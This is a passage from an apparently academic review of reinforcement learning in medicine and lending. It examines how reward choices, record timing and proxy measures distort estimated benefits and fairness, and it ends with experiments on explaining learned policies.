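| Normal blood pressure and signs of excess fluid | Maximum fluid | 37.4% |

They then deducted 30 points from the reward for each hazardous action and retrained the system. They had chosen the size of the penalty by trial and error, the same method used by the driving researchers whom Knox and colleagues interviewed.

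The doctors had taken a hazardous action at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points, or 2.2%. The original AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079 points, and the version retrained with the penalty at 18,929, or 1.9%. The penalty reduced hazardous recommendations by about 6%. A fixed rule could have removed all of them, because each hazard is defined by recorded measurements and a dose.

But some of the actions labelled "hazardous" may have been correct. Patients whose low blood pressure was left untreated tended to be fairly well otherwise. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that the records probably include some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, and others who needed unusual blood pressures for medical reasons. The label is therefore confounded too, and a lower count of hazardous actions is only rough evidence of greater safety.

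Festor and colleagues conclude that the change made the system safer without substantially reducing its performance. They estimated a return of 90 for the retrained policy, 99.5 for the original and 0 for the doctors. These figures are hard to believe. On the scale used in 2018, a return of 0 would mean that half of the doctors' patients died, but 18.9% of the patients in the original Boston data died within 90 days. A return of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died under the original policy. The retrained policy's score also includes the new penalties, which makes it hard to compare with the original policy's score. The researchers describe their work as necessary but not sufficient, and did not estimate whether avoiding the four hazards would improve patients' outcomes.

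### How much depends on the reward

In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) tested how much reward choices, such as a penalty of 30, affect the results. They studied ventilator settings for COVID-19 patients, using 1,118 admissions to Dutch intensive-care units. Part of their reward tracked how well the lungs were exchanging gases during treatment. The rest came at the end and depended on survival, length of stay and where the patient went after leaving hospital.

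Nobody knows the right balance between the two parts, so the researchers trained models with six weightings. This produced 138,240 policies, of which 17,182 looked good under the weighting used to train them. When the researchers scored those 17,182 policies under the other five weightings, 44% did poorly.

Chance probably explains some of these failures. Only about 335 admissions were available for testing, and with so many policies to choose from, some would have scored well by luck. A policy may also fail under another weighting because it suits different priorities. Roggeveen and colleagues suggest asking patients whether they put survival or quality of life first and choosing the model accordingly. A policy that does well under a patient's own weighting might be better for that patient than one that does acceptably under all six.

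Testing several weightings can't reveal something that every version of the reward omits. It also did not detect a fault in at least one model whose policies passed both rounds. That model consistently undervalued one combination of air pressure and oxygen. The researchers discovered this only by examining its predictions for each setting, and they thought the bias could disqualify the model from clinical use.

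### An apparent gain in stroke treatment

Rhee's stroke study is the most detailed test of whether an apparent gain comes from better treatment or from the way researchers measure it. The patients came from 20 South Korean hospitals, and the policy chose among six combinations of drugs for preventing clots and lowering cholesterol. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, measured on a standard scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee wrote 14 versions of the reward.

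With a conventional reward function, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0069. Adding a penalty for patients who got worse in the first three days raised the gain to 0.0101, and chance alone would rarely produce an improvement that large (p = 0.0002). According to a common check for confounding, only an unrecorded cause very strongly linked to both treatment and outcome could have explained the gain away.

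Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability from what was known before treatment, and subtracted the prediction from the outcome. Suppose two patients both end at 3 on the scale, but the model had predicted 2 for one and 5 for the other. Both get the same ordinary reward, but the corrected reward is negative for the first patient, who did worse than expected, and positive for the second.

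| Reward | Apparent gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| With penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability corrected for expected outcome | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early worsening both corrected | +0.0025 | 0.291 |

After the full correction, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The same happened with disability after one year among 35,744 patients, where a gain of 0.0133 became a loss of 0.0004.

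According to Rhee, the ordinary reward partly measures how sick patients were to begin with. In theory, though, the correction should not change the gap between the policies, because a prediction made before treatment is the same whichever policy treats the patient. Subtracting it lowers both policies' returns equally, much as the starting state's potential does in reward shaping. The gap did shrink, so the original estimate probably confused severity with the effect of treatment. The predictions used 743 facts about each patient and the policy's state only 421, so the reward may have reflected some information about severity that the state lacked. The corrected reward also dropped an extra penalty for death and a bonus for a very good recovery, which may also have affected the gap.

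Even before the correction, the gain was only 0.0101. That is about 6% of 0.167, the reward value of one point on the disability scale, which is the smallest change Rhee counts as important to patients. The correction may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate, but restoring it would still leave a gain of only about 0.0045. The study doesn't rule out that such policies can help, because most of these hospitals' patients already received the treatment that guidelines recommend, which left little to improve, and the recorded state barely changed between the two decisions.

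Rhee also reviewed three highly cited medical studies, including the AI Clinician, that reported gains of 10% to 32%. None used fitted Q-evaluation or reported a check for this kind of confounding in the reward.

### Errors in the timing of records

A complete record can still mislead if researchers put its events in the wrong order. Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most learning methods are easier to use with regular steps, so researchers divide the record into equal blocks of time and average what happened in each. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) found this practice in 43 of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. Four-hour blocks, which were used for the AI Clinician, are standard in sepsis research.

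Suppose a patient's blood pressure is dangerously low at 8:00, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 9:00, and the pressure is normal from 10:00 until noon. The recorded state should show the low pressure that prompted the treatment. But if it uses the average pressure from 8:00 to noon, it includes the effect of the vasopressor and may look nearly normal. The doctor would then appear in the data to have given a vasopressor to someone who hardly needed it.

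The recommended solution is to take the state from the previous block, but this can cause the opposite error. If a patient's glucose rises at 8:10 and a nurse increases the insulin at 8:24, the state comes from before 8:00, when the glucose was normal. The high reading falls in the same block as the insulin and appears to be caused by it. Frost and colleagues examined the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions and found this reversal in more than 70% of the cases where staff responded to an abnormal reading. It was common even with one-hour blocks, because the typical response to high glucose took only 14 minutes.

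The researchers measured the consequences in a diabetes simulator that US regulators accept in place of animal tests. They recorded the decisions of a fairly competent policy as it treated virtual patients at irregular intervals, then trained three kinds of learning system on the original records and on versions with regular intervals. Each trained system then treated six virtual patients who were not in the training records.

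Systems trained on records grouped into four-hour blocks did worse than the policy that had produced the records, and up to 60% worse than systems trained on the original timings. Fitted Q-evaluation on the blocked records nevertheless predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the systems achieved. The evaluation used the same distorted records as the training, so an action that wrongly appeared to help in one also appeared to help in the other. For the same reason, the evaluation would not detect a state that already contains the effect of the treatment. Splitting the patients into training and test groups doesn't help if the researchers process both groups' records in the same way.

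The size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals. The simulator spaced decisions at random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, and its virtual patients were much simpler than people in intensive care. But the reversed order of events also appeared in real records.

### The case for learning from records

The same experiment also provides some of the best evidence for the approach. When Frost and colleagues kept the original timings, two of the three learning systems clearly outperformed the policy that had produced their data, and the retrospective estimates of their returns were fairly accurate. So a system can learn a better treatment policy than the one that produced its data, at least when the records contain everything that influenced the decisions, which the simulation guaranteed but a hospital can't.

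Komorowski and colleagues calculated that even a small percentage reduction in sepsis deaths would save tens of thousands of lives a year worldwide. Doctors treat sepsis in widely different ways, so the records allow many natural, though imperfect, comparisons between treatments.

Researchers might make more use of these data with better rewards. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* builds seven rewards from the criteria doctors use to diagnose sepsis, so that the system gets feedback as a patient improves or worsens and not only at the end. Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argue in *Reward the Reward Designer* that reward design is the main obstacle to medical use and that researchers should publish and compare rewards as contributions in their own right. Doing so would make it easier to repeat in medicine the kind of audit Knox and colleagues carried out for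 driving.

Objectives can also be based on people's preferences. Roggeveen and colleagues, for example, suggest letting patients choose between survival and quality of life. Zhao agrees that preferences can make a reward easier to specify, but points out that somebody still has to decide whose preferences count. A better reward might make the AI Clinician account for kidney damage, but it can't supply information missing from the records, such as unrecorded fluid loss or the correct order of events.

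Trials on patients remain rare. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 relied entirely on past records, two used simulators and three tested their systems prospectively on people. At least one of those three concerned insulin for diabetes, where frequent glucose readings soon show whether a dose was wrong. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, still describes most of the evidence on using AI to guide fluids in sepsis as retrospective and useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses.

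### Six rungs of evidence

Zhao orders the evidence a medical policy needs into six levels. Stored records can help with the first four but can't replace the last two.

| Rung | Question | What stored records can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the states, actions and reward make clinical sense? | What hospitals measured, and how reliably |
| Identification | Can the data support the comparison? | Whether doctors tried the proposed treatments on similar patients |
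| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | An estimate, if nothing important is missing |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Results for other rewards, hospitals, years and patient groups |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in actual care? | A reason to run the study, but no answer |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after deployment? | Nothing until the policy is in use |

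Much of the work on the lower rungs is less technical than it looks. For example, a record may show that a doctor ordered a drug but not that the patient received it. On the second rung, researchers can rule out a policy that recommends treatments doctors hardly ever used, but they can't prove that no hidden cause affected the doctors' choices. Rhee's study reached the third rung with a statistically significant gain, but the gain did not hold up in a stress test.

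Komorowski and colleagues tested their policy on another hospital's records. Such a test can show whether the policy's estimated performance holds for different patients treated by their own doctors. The test is limited because, if doctors start to follow the policy, their patients may end up in conditions that were rare in both sets of records.

For this reason, Zhao treats a good retrospective result as an early finding that can justify further study, and proposes testing in stages. In one stage, a silent trial, the policy runs on live hospital data but nobody sees its advice. This could expose practical faults without putting patients at risk. For instance, the AI Clinician learned from some laboratory results that doctors would not have had when they made the decision, and a silent trial would reveal such a delay almost immediately. A silent trial would not show whether the advice helps,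 however. Doctors may ignore, delay or change a recommendation, so a prospective study has to measure the results of the doctors and the policy together. Once doctors use the policy routinely, it also starts to affect the records that researchers would use to train later policies.

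## Measurements of unequal treatment between groups

Most studies of learned treatment policies report one average over all patients. That average can rise while one group gets worse care, so researchers have to measure each group separately to find out whether a policy treats them equally.

### Four ways bias enters

A reward can measure the same outcome differently in two groups. For example, a hospital might reward a system for saving money. If one group's care costs less because those patients have trouble seeing a doctor, the system gets less reward for keeping them well.

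A system that learns from past records can repeat the discrimination in them even if its reward is fair. Suppose doctors treated one group later in the course of an illness than they treated other patients. In the records, the treatment would appear to work poorly for that group, and the system might recommend less of it for them.

A system can also explore one group too little, which leaves it with poor estimates for people it rarely serves. Zhao points out that this can sustain itself, because giving a group fewer resources lowers the observed benefit, which seems to justify giving it even fewer. *FairSense* (2025) reports simulations in which finding more of the incidents outside known hot spots was important for long-term fairness.

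Even with fair measurements and plenty of data, an average can improve while a minority is made worse off. In the traffic example, leaving one car stuck on the ramp shortened the average journey.

### How a 30% difference excludes a whole group

Suppose a hospital has two groups of 100 equally ill patients, and a call from a nurse prevents 0.3 admissions on average in either group. The hospital records an admission as costing 10,000 in the first group and 7,000 in the second, because the second group has poorer access to care and receives less of it. A system that can assign 100 calls is rewarded for the money it saves. Each call saves 0.3 × 10,000 = 3,000 in the first group and 0.3 × 7,000 = 2,100 in the second.

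| Calls to first group | Calls to second group | Admissions averted | Recorded savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 30 | 300,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 255,000 |
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 210,000 |

All three plans avert 30 admissions, but the first earns the most reward, so the system never calls anyone in the second group. Even a small difference in cost would exclude the whole group. If an admission in the second group cost 9,900, a call there would save 2,970, less than the 3,000 saved by a call in the first group.

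The second group gets no calls in this example because every patient benefits equally. If the benefit of a call were instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 admissions averted in each group, a patient in the second group would get a call only if it would help about 43% more than a call to someone in the first. The system would make about 59 calls to the first group and 41 to the second, while a fair measure would give 50 to each. Total admissions averted would fall only from 45 to about 44.5, so a hospital that tracked only the total would probably miss the problem.

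The system also stops learning about the people it excludes. Suppose a call to a patient in the second group actually averts 0.5 admissions, perhaps because those patients have nobody else to ask for help. Each call would then save 3,500, even at the lower recorded cost, and the system should switch to calling them. But it never calls them, so its estimate stays at 0.3.

Exploration could correct that estimate but not the costs. If a call to the second group does avert 0.3 admissions, experimental calls will save 2,100 each, which will confirm that calls to the first group save more money. Discovering the error requires counting admissions instead of money.

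### Health costs in place of health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented a real case of this kind, though in a prediction system rather than a reinforcement learning one. Hospitals used commercial software to decide which patients to offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, US health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. The developers chose to have the software predict each patient's future medical costs, and that choice played much the same role as a reward does in reinforcement learning.

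The researchers compared the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital with the patients' health over the following year. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

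The software did not use race as an input. The bias arose because Black patients cost \$1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors.

Checking the predictions against actual costs, a common test for bias, would have made the software look fair, because costs were the same flawed measure used in training. The software predicted costs about equally well for both races. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost \$5,147 and White patients \$4,995.

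Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new predictors on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table covers the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
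| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, although all three targets are reasonable measures of who might benefit. The researchers kept the training method the same, so the experiment is strong evidence that the target caused much of the bias.

They also simulated replacing healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the proportion of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The widely quoted 46.5% is probably higher than any real predictor could reach, because the simulation used illnesses recorded after the software had made its predictions.

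Human review raised the share of Black patients in the programme only slightly. Doctors saw the scores along with other information and had a say in who joined, and 19.2% of those who joined were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random among those with similar scores, and 26.9% if the ones with the worst predicted health had been picked.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut one measure of the bias by 84%. The study shows who qualified for help, but not how much missing out harmed patients.

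### Fair decisions that lead to unequal results

Lending research shows how a rule that treats groups equally today can still leave one of them worse off later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a single round of loans using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. In their simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. If the chance of repayment is $\rho$, the expected change in score is

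$$75\rho - 150(1-\rho) = 225\rho - 150$$

A loan therefore helps the borrower, on average, only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. In one version, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it profits on average only if the chance is above 80%. A bank that seeks only profit would refuse someone with a 75% chance of repaying, whose score would rise by about 19 points on average. A fairness rule can help if it leads the bank to lend to such people, but if it leads the bank to lend to people with a 60% chance, their scores will fall by 15 points on average.

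In one version of their lending model, Liu and colleagues required a bank to lend to the same share of Black and White applicants, and the Black group's expected credit score fell. The same rule did not lower that score in a second version, where a default cost the bank ten times what it earned on a repaid loan. Equality of opportunity, which requires the bank to lend to the same share of those in each group who would repay, did not lower the Black group's expected score in either version.

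In Liu and colleagues' model, a refusal has no effect on a person's score, so the model leaves out some of the harm of refusing people. They found that fairness rules are less likely to backfire if the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays, so the argument against such rules is weaker when measurements are biased against that group.

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google extended the model to many rounds. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, reports that equality of opportunity in every round does not produce equality over the whole period. Suppose a bank approves 50% of the applicants who would repay in the first year and 90% in the second, with the same rates for both groups. If most of one group applied in the first year and most of the other in the second, the first group's overall approval rate among those who would repay would be much lower.

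| | Approved in year 1 | Approved in year 2 | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 50 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 86% |
| Second group | 450 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 54% |

Srinivasan also warns that a bank can't find all such problems by testing on its own records, because they don't show whether the people it refused loans would have repaid them.

These lenders did not use reinforcement learning. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) trained reinforcement learning systems to lend to 12,000 simulated men and 12,000 simulated women. The men started out wealthier. In the simulation, members of a wealthier group apply more often, and each approval encourages further applications. The table shows results for a system that accounts for these responses when it learns.

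| What the lender pursued | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's gain in wealth ÷ women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Profit and equality of opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Profit and equal wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

Equality of opportunity made little difference to the wealth gap. The system soon approved creditworthy men and women at nearly the same rate, so the rule no longer affected its decisions and it optimized for profit. But men applied about four times as often as women and received about four times as many loans per person. The share of women receiving a loan in each simulated period peaked at 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, describes a related danger in another lending simulation, where a system can appear to get fairer because disadvantaged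 applicants have given up applying.

A small gap between groups can also hide exclusion within them. One rule was meant to raise the approval rate of whichever group had the lower one. Under this rule, the average wealth gap ended at only 208, but a quarter of the men and a sixth of the women never got a loan.

Palit and colleagues conclude that lenders should aim for equal outcomes, but borrowers who default in their simulator lose nothing, which favours this conclusion. In Liu and colleagues' model, a borrower who defaults loses 150 credit-score points, so lending widely enough to equalise outcomes could do serious harm. The result also depends on the learning method. A standard reinforcement learning system with the same equal-wealth objective overshot equality, and women's wealth grew about five times as much as men's.

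### Reward models and dialect

A reward model can also introduce bias. If the people who judged the answers are not representative of the chatbot's users, the reward may reflect the judges' prejudices or their unfamiliarity with how other people write.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software to translate them into the dialect. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better answer higher. All 17 were less accurate on the translated versions, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%.

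Some of these errors concerned safety. When a user asked in mainstream English for a partner's phone PIN, one reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that revealed the PIN. It reversed that ranking when the same request and answers were in the dialect.

All 17 reward models also gave higher scores to the mainstream English version of a text than to its machine translation into African American Language. But on another 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, nine models significantly favoured African American Language, six favoured mainstream English and two showed no clear preference. Awkward wording may therefore partly explain the translations' lower scores. In an earlier evaluation, speakers of the dialect had rated one step of the translation method 3 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.7 for preserving the meaning. The test on human writing is also limited because it gave the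 models texts without any prompt, which is not how developers normally use them.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) also found an inconsistent pattern. Reward models gave higher scores to isolated fragments found only in African American English than to those found only in standard English. In full reasoning problems, they penalised dialect by amounts that varied with the task and model. The two audits are good evidence that reward models treat dialects differently, but not that they always prefer mainstream English.

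Mire and colleagues also found that the models rewarded replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in the dialect. Training on such a reward would probably push a chatbot towards answering everyone in mainstream English. Whether that is a fault depends on what speakers of the dialect want, and the researchers call for more work with those speakers. The audit compared scores for existing texts and did not involve training a chatbot on the rewards, so it can't show how much of the bias would reach users.

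### Subgroup results from reinforcement learning

There is very little direct evidence about how deployed reinforcement learning systems treat different groups. Zhao describes healthcare research as "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence". The best-known measurement of bias in health software, by Obermeyer and colleagues, is of a prediction system rather than a reinforcement learning system.

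In *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025) used records of 3,175 people in Virginia and Washington state who had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. At each step, their system recommends one of nine actions, such as help with housing, food or a chronic illness. Its reward depends mainly on avoiding emergency visits and hospital stays. In a simulation based on held-out records, 46% of patients had an emergency visit or hospital stay under its recommendations, compared with 58% under the care teams' own decisions.

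The researchers also report smaller gaps between groups for the system than for the care teams. The gap by race and ethnicity was 5.6% for the system and 8.9% for the care teams, and the gap by gender was 3.8% and 5.3%. They consider a gap of up to 5% acceptable, so the system met their standard for gender but not for race and ethnicity.

These figures are weak evidence of fairness. The test set had 318 patients, and if it matched the whole sample, about 38 were Black, 16 Hispanic and three Asian. One patient's outcome could change the rate for the Asian group by about 33 percentage points. The researchers also describe the gap in two ways, as a difference in the rates of correct and incorrect predictions and as a difference in the rate of acute events. It is unclear how the first applies to a choice among nine kinds of help.

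The estimated benefit has a similar problem. The system recommended support for substance use in 26% of cases, but care teams had chosen it in fewer than 0.1%, so the records contain almost no examples of what happens after that choice. The system's reward could also repeat the error in the cost-based software, because it counts someone who needs a hospital but can't get to one as a success. Basu and colleagues, who work at the company Waymark, call for a randomised trial to confirm the results.

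### Disagreement over remedies

Designers can add fairness to the reward, impose it as a constraint, or change what they measure. The calls example shows how differently these three approaches work.

The hospital could add fairness to the reward by deducting a penalty for each extra call one group receives over the other. Moving one call from the second group to the first raises savings by 900 and widens the difference by two calls, so any penalty above 450 produces an even split. At 440, the system still gives every call to the first group, so a penalty set slightly too low does not reduce the difference at all.

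A constraint is more predictable. If the hospital requires at least 40 calls to each group, the second group gets exactly 40, and the system keeps collecting data on both groups. But someone has to choose the number, and a system can satisfy a constraint on decisions while the gap between the groups widens, as Palit and colleagues' lender example shows. Liu and colleagues add that applying different rules to different groups, such as separate credit thresholds, may face legal challenges.

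Some researchers therefore constrain later results instead of decisions. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats long-term fairness as a requirement on the states people end up in rather than on the rewards. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, present a method for training classifiers, which sort people into categories. They prove that the method's chance of returning a model with an unfair long-term impact stays below a limit the user sets. Such methods need data on long-term effects, and this data is hardest to get for people whom earlier systems turned away.

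Obermeyer and colleagues favour changing what developers measure. Their 84% reduction came from a new prediction target, without race as an input or any new statistical technique. In the calls example, the hospital would reward averted admissions instead of savings. Every call would then earn 0.3 in either group, which removes the incentive to exclude anyone. But every way of dividing the calls would earn the same total, so the system could still give them all to the first group. A better measure also can't remove a real disadvantage, such as the women's lower starting wealth in the lending simulation. The strongest case is for correcting the measure first and adding a constraint if the results are still unacceptable.

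### Equal access, equal benefit and equal outcome

Designers who want a fair policy still have to decide what should be equal. Suppose the second group is now sicker than the first and harder to help. Without calls, the first group would have 40 admissions and the second 60. The hospital can again make 100 calls, and each call averts 0.3 admissions in the first group or 0.2 in the second.

| Aim | Calls (first, second) | Admissions averted | Admissions remaining | Total remaining |
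|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest admissions | 100, 0 | 30, 0 | 10, 60 | 70 |
| Equal access | 50, 50 | 15, 10 | 25, 50 | 75 |
| Equal benefit | 40, 60 | 12, 12 | 28, 48 | 76 |
| Equal outcome | 0, 100 | 0, 20 | 40, 40 | 80 |

Equal access gives both groups the same number of calls, but the second group gains less from them. Equal benefit gives the second group extra calls to make up for this. Equal outcome must also make up for the second group's worse health. Doing this uses every call the hospital has and leaves ten more people in hospital than the plan with the fewest admissions.

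These measurements are all correct, so better data would not determine which plan to use. Zhao recommends that researchers state which kind of equality they chose and report results for several kinds. They should also report the uncertainty for each group, because when groups are small, a small measured gap is poor evidence that a policy works equally well for both.

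## Experiments on whether people can understand a learned decision

If a learned policy sends a patient home, she may want to know why, and average results for her group won't explain the decision. It is hard to explain because the policy chose the action for the rewards it predicted at later steps, so the decision rests on events that haven't happened yet and may never happen. In most modern systems, a neural network makes these predictions by combining thousands or millions of numbers adjusted in training, none of which can be read as a reason.

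Many systems express their predictions as Q-values. The Q-value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the total reward the system predicts if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. The system picks the action with the highest Q-value. If one dose has a Q-value of 61.2 and another 60.8, a doctor can see that the system rates the first slightly higher, but not whether it predicts fewer deaths or a shorter hospital stay.

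People also mean different things when they ask for an explanation. A relative may want to know why the system sent this patient home today. A hospital manager may want to know how the policy behaves in general, such as which patients it tends to keep longer. Somebody else may ask why the reward treats a readmission as ten times as bad as a bed-day. No analysis of the network can answer that last question, because people chose the number and only they can explain why.

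### Splitting a prediction into parts

Reward decomposition makes a single choice easier to read. The designers first sort the reward into types, such as safety, speed and cost, and record each type separately during training. The system then learns a separate prediction for each type $c$, and the total is their sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The system still picks the action with the highest total, but people can now compare the parts of each total. For example, a self-driving car behind a slow lorry could overtake or wait.

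| Part of the predicted return | Overtake | Wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | -6 | -1 | -5 |
| Speed | 9 | 2 | +7 |
| Fuel cost | -2 | -1 | -1 |
| Comfort | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | +2 |

The car overtakes. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey, describes two ways to present such a comparison. A reward difference explanation gives the whole last column, while a minimal sufficient explanation gives only the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the minimal explanation includes speed and leaves out comfort, because speed's advantage of 7 alone exceeds the combined disadvantage of 6.

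A passenger could learn from this that the car accepts some extra danger to save time. A designer who thinks the safety difference should be -50 has found a fault, either in the reward or in the prediction. But the table has rows only for things the designers put in the reward, so if they forgot noise, there will be no row for it.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested this method on 124 people at a US university, none of whom had taken a course on AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple war game in which it had to choose one of four areas of the map to attack at each of 14 decision points. Each time, they guessed the target and then saw what the agent did. One group also saw bars for six types of predicted reward. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that most affected a prediction. A third saw both,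 and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

People who had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005), but neither explanation was enough on its own. The bars also revealed a fault in the agent, which predicted large penalties for harming its own side even though, after training, it seemed to attack friends only when it had no other option. It had learned those predictions while exploring, when it sometimes attacked friends at random. Only about one in eight of the people who saw the bars noticed the fault (eight people), and no one else did.

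Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. No group improved as the game went on, and none did better than guessing when the agent made a counter-intuitive choice. At three decision points, people with both explanations predicted worst and those with none predicted best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) likewise cites earlier work in which people found raw rewards and costs overwhelming when the policy was complex.

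### Highlighting influential inputs

To make a saliency map, researchers record the network's output for a given input, change one small part of the input, and run the network again. On a game screen they might blur a patch. If the output changes a lot, they colour that patch brightly on the map. They then repeat this for every patch. (Other versions calculate the sensitivity directly or hide whole objects.)

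The map shows which parts of the input affect the output, but not why. If a dosing system's map highlights blood pressure, the network may be treating low pressure as a danger or using the reading as a stand-in for something else in the records. Blurring can also produce images that never occur in the game, and the network may respond to them unpredictably.

Researchers have nevertheless drawn confident conclusions from saliency maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour. Only three of these claims came with any further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested at all, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

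They then tested three such claims of their own, using versions of two Atari games that let them change the state of the game.

| Game | What the map suggested | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | The agent aims at gaps in the wall of bricks | Move the bricks, and the gap with them, sideways | The highlighting did not reliably follow the gap |
| Amidar | The agent uses the displayed score as a guide | Change the displayed score | The maps stayed similar, while play got worse by differing amounts |
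| Amidar | The agent watches for enemies close to it | Move enemies nearer or further away | Distance had almost no effect on the highlighting |

The Breakout claim was popular, and anyone who saw the original map would probably have believed it. A map can therefore look convincing even when the claim based on it is false. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. They tested only two games and one kind of agent, so the result doesn't show how often such claims are wrong. Testing a claim in medicine would be harder, because nobody can change one fact about a patient and leave everything else realistic.

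### Copying a policy into a decision tree

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the blood pressure below 65?" and, if so, "Has the patient already had two litres of fluid?" To explain a whole policy, researchers can run it in many situations, record its action in each, and train a tree to predict the action from the state. People then read the tree instead of the network.

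How much the tree explains depends on how closely it matches the original policy. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines a tree's fidelity as the percentage of states in which it chooses the same action as the original policy. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) found that decision trees predicted an agent's individual actions 94.1% of the time in a pole-balancing task with four inputs, but only 80.3% of the time in a small strategy game with 14 inputs. If mismatches were independent, the pole-balancing tree would match 18 decisions in a row about a third of the time, and the strategy-game tree about 2% of the time.

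A bigger decision tree can match the policy better, but it is harder to read. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites an argument that a deep tree can be harder for people to follow than a small neural network. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports that cutting branches did not reduce reward at first, but the policies got worse once the trees became too simple. The study measured readability by counting the ends of branches and did not test whether people understood the trees.

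The SILVER study asked 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning to use a decision tree to predict which action the tree would choose in several situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man. A correct answer shows that a participant can read the tree, but it shows that they understand the original policy only in situations where the tree and the policy choose the same action.

### Guessing which reward an agent was trained on

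To help people catch a bad reward, explanations should let them tell what an agent is pursuing. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for staying alive, and one for dying as soon as possible. They then recruited 100 people online, showed them explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which of the four goals each agent had.

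| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did after a similar moment in training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards predicted for the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

Only the video let people identify every goal clearly more often than by guessing. The predicted rewards helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to die, because it was the only one with negative rewards and people could spot the minus sign. Even with the video, people recognised that agent in only 45 of 100 answers. With the saliency map, people most often answered that its goal was to eat dots.

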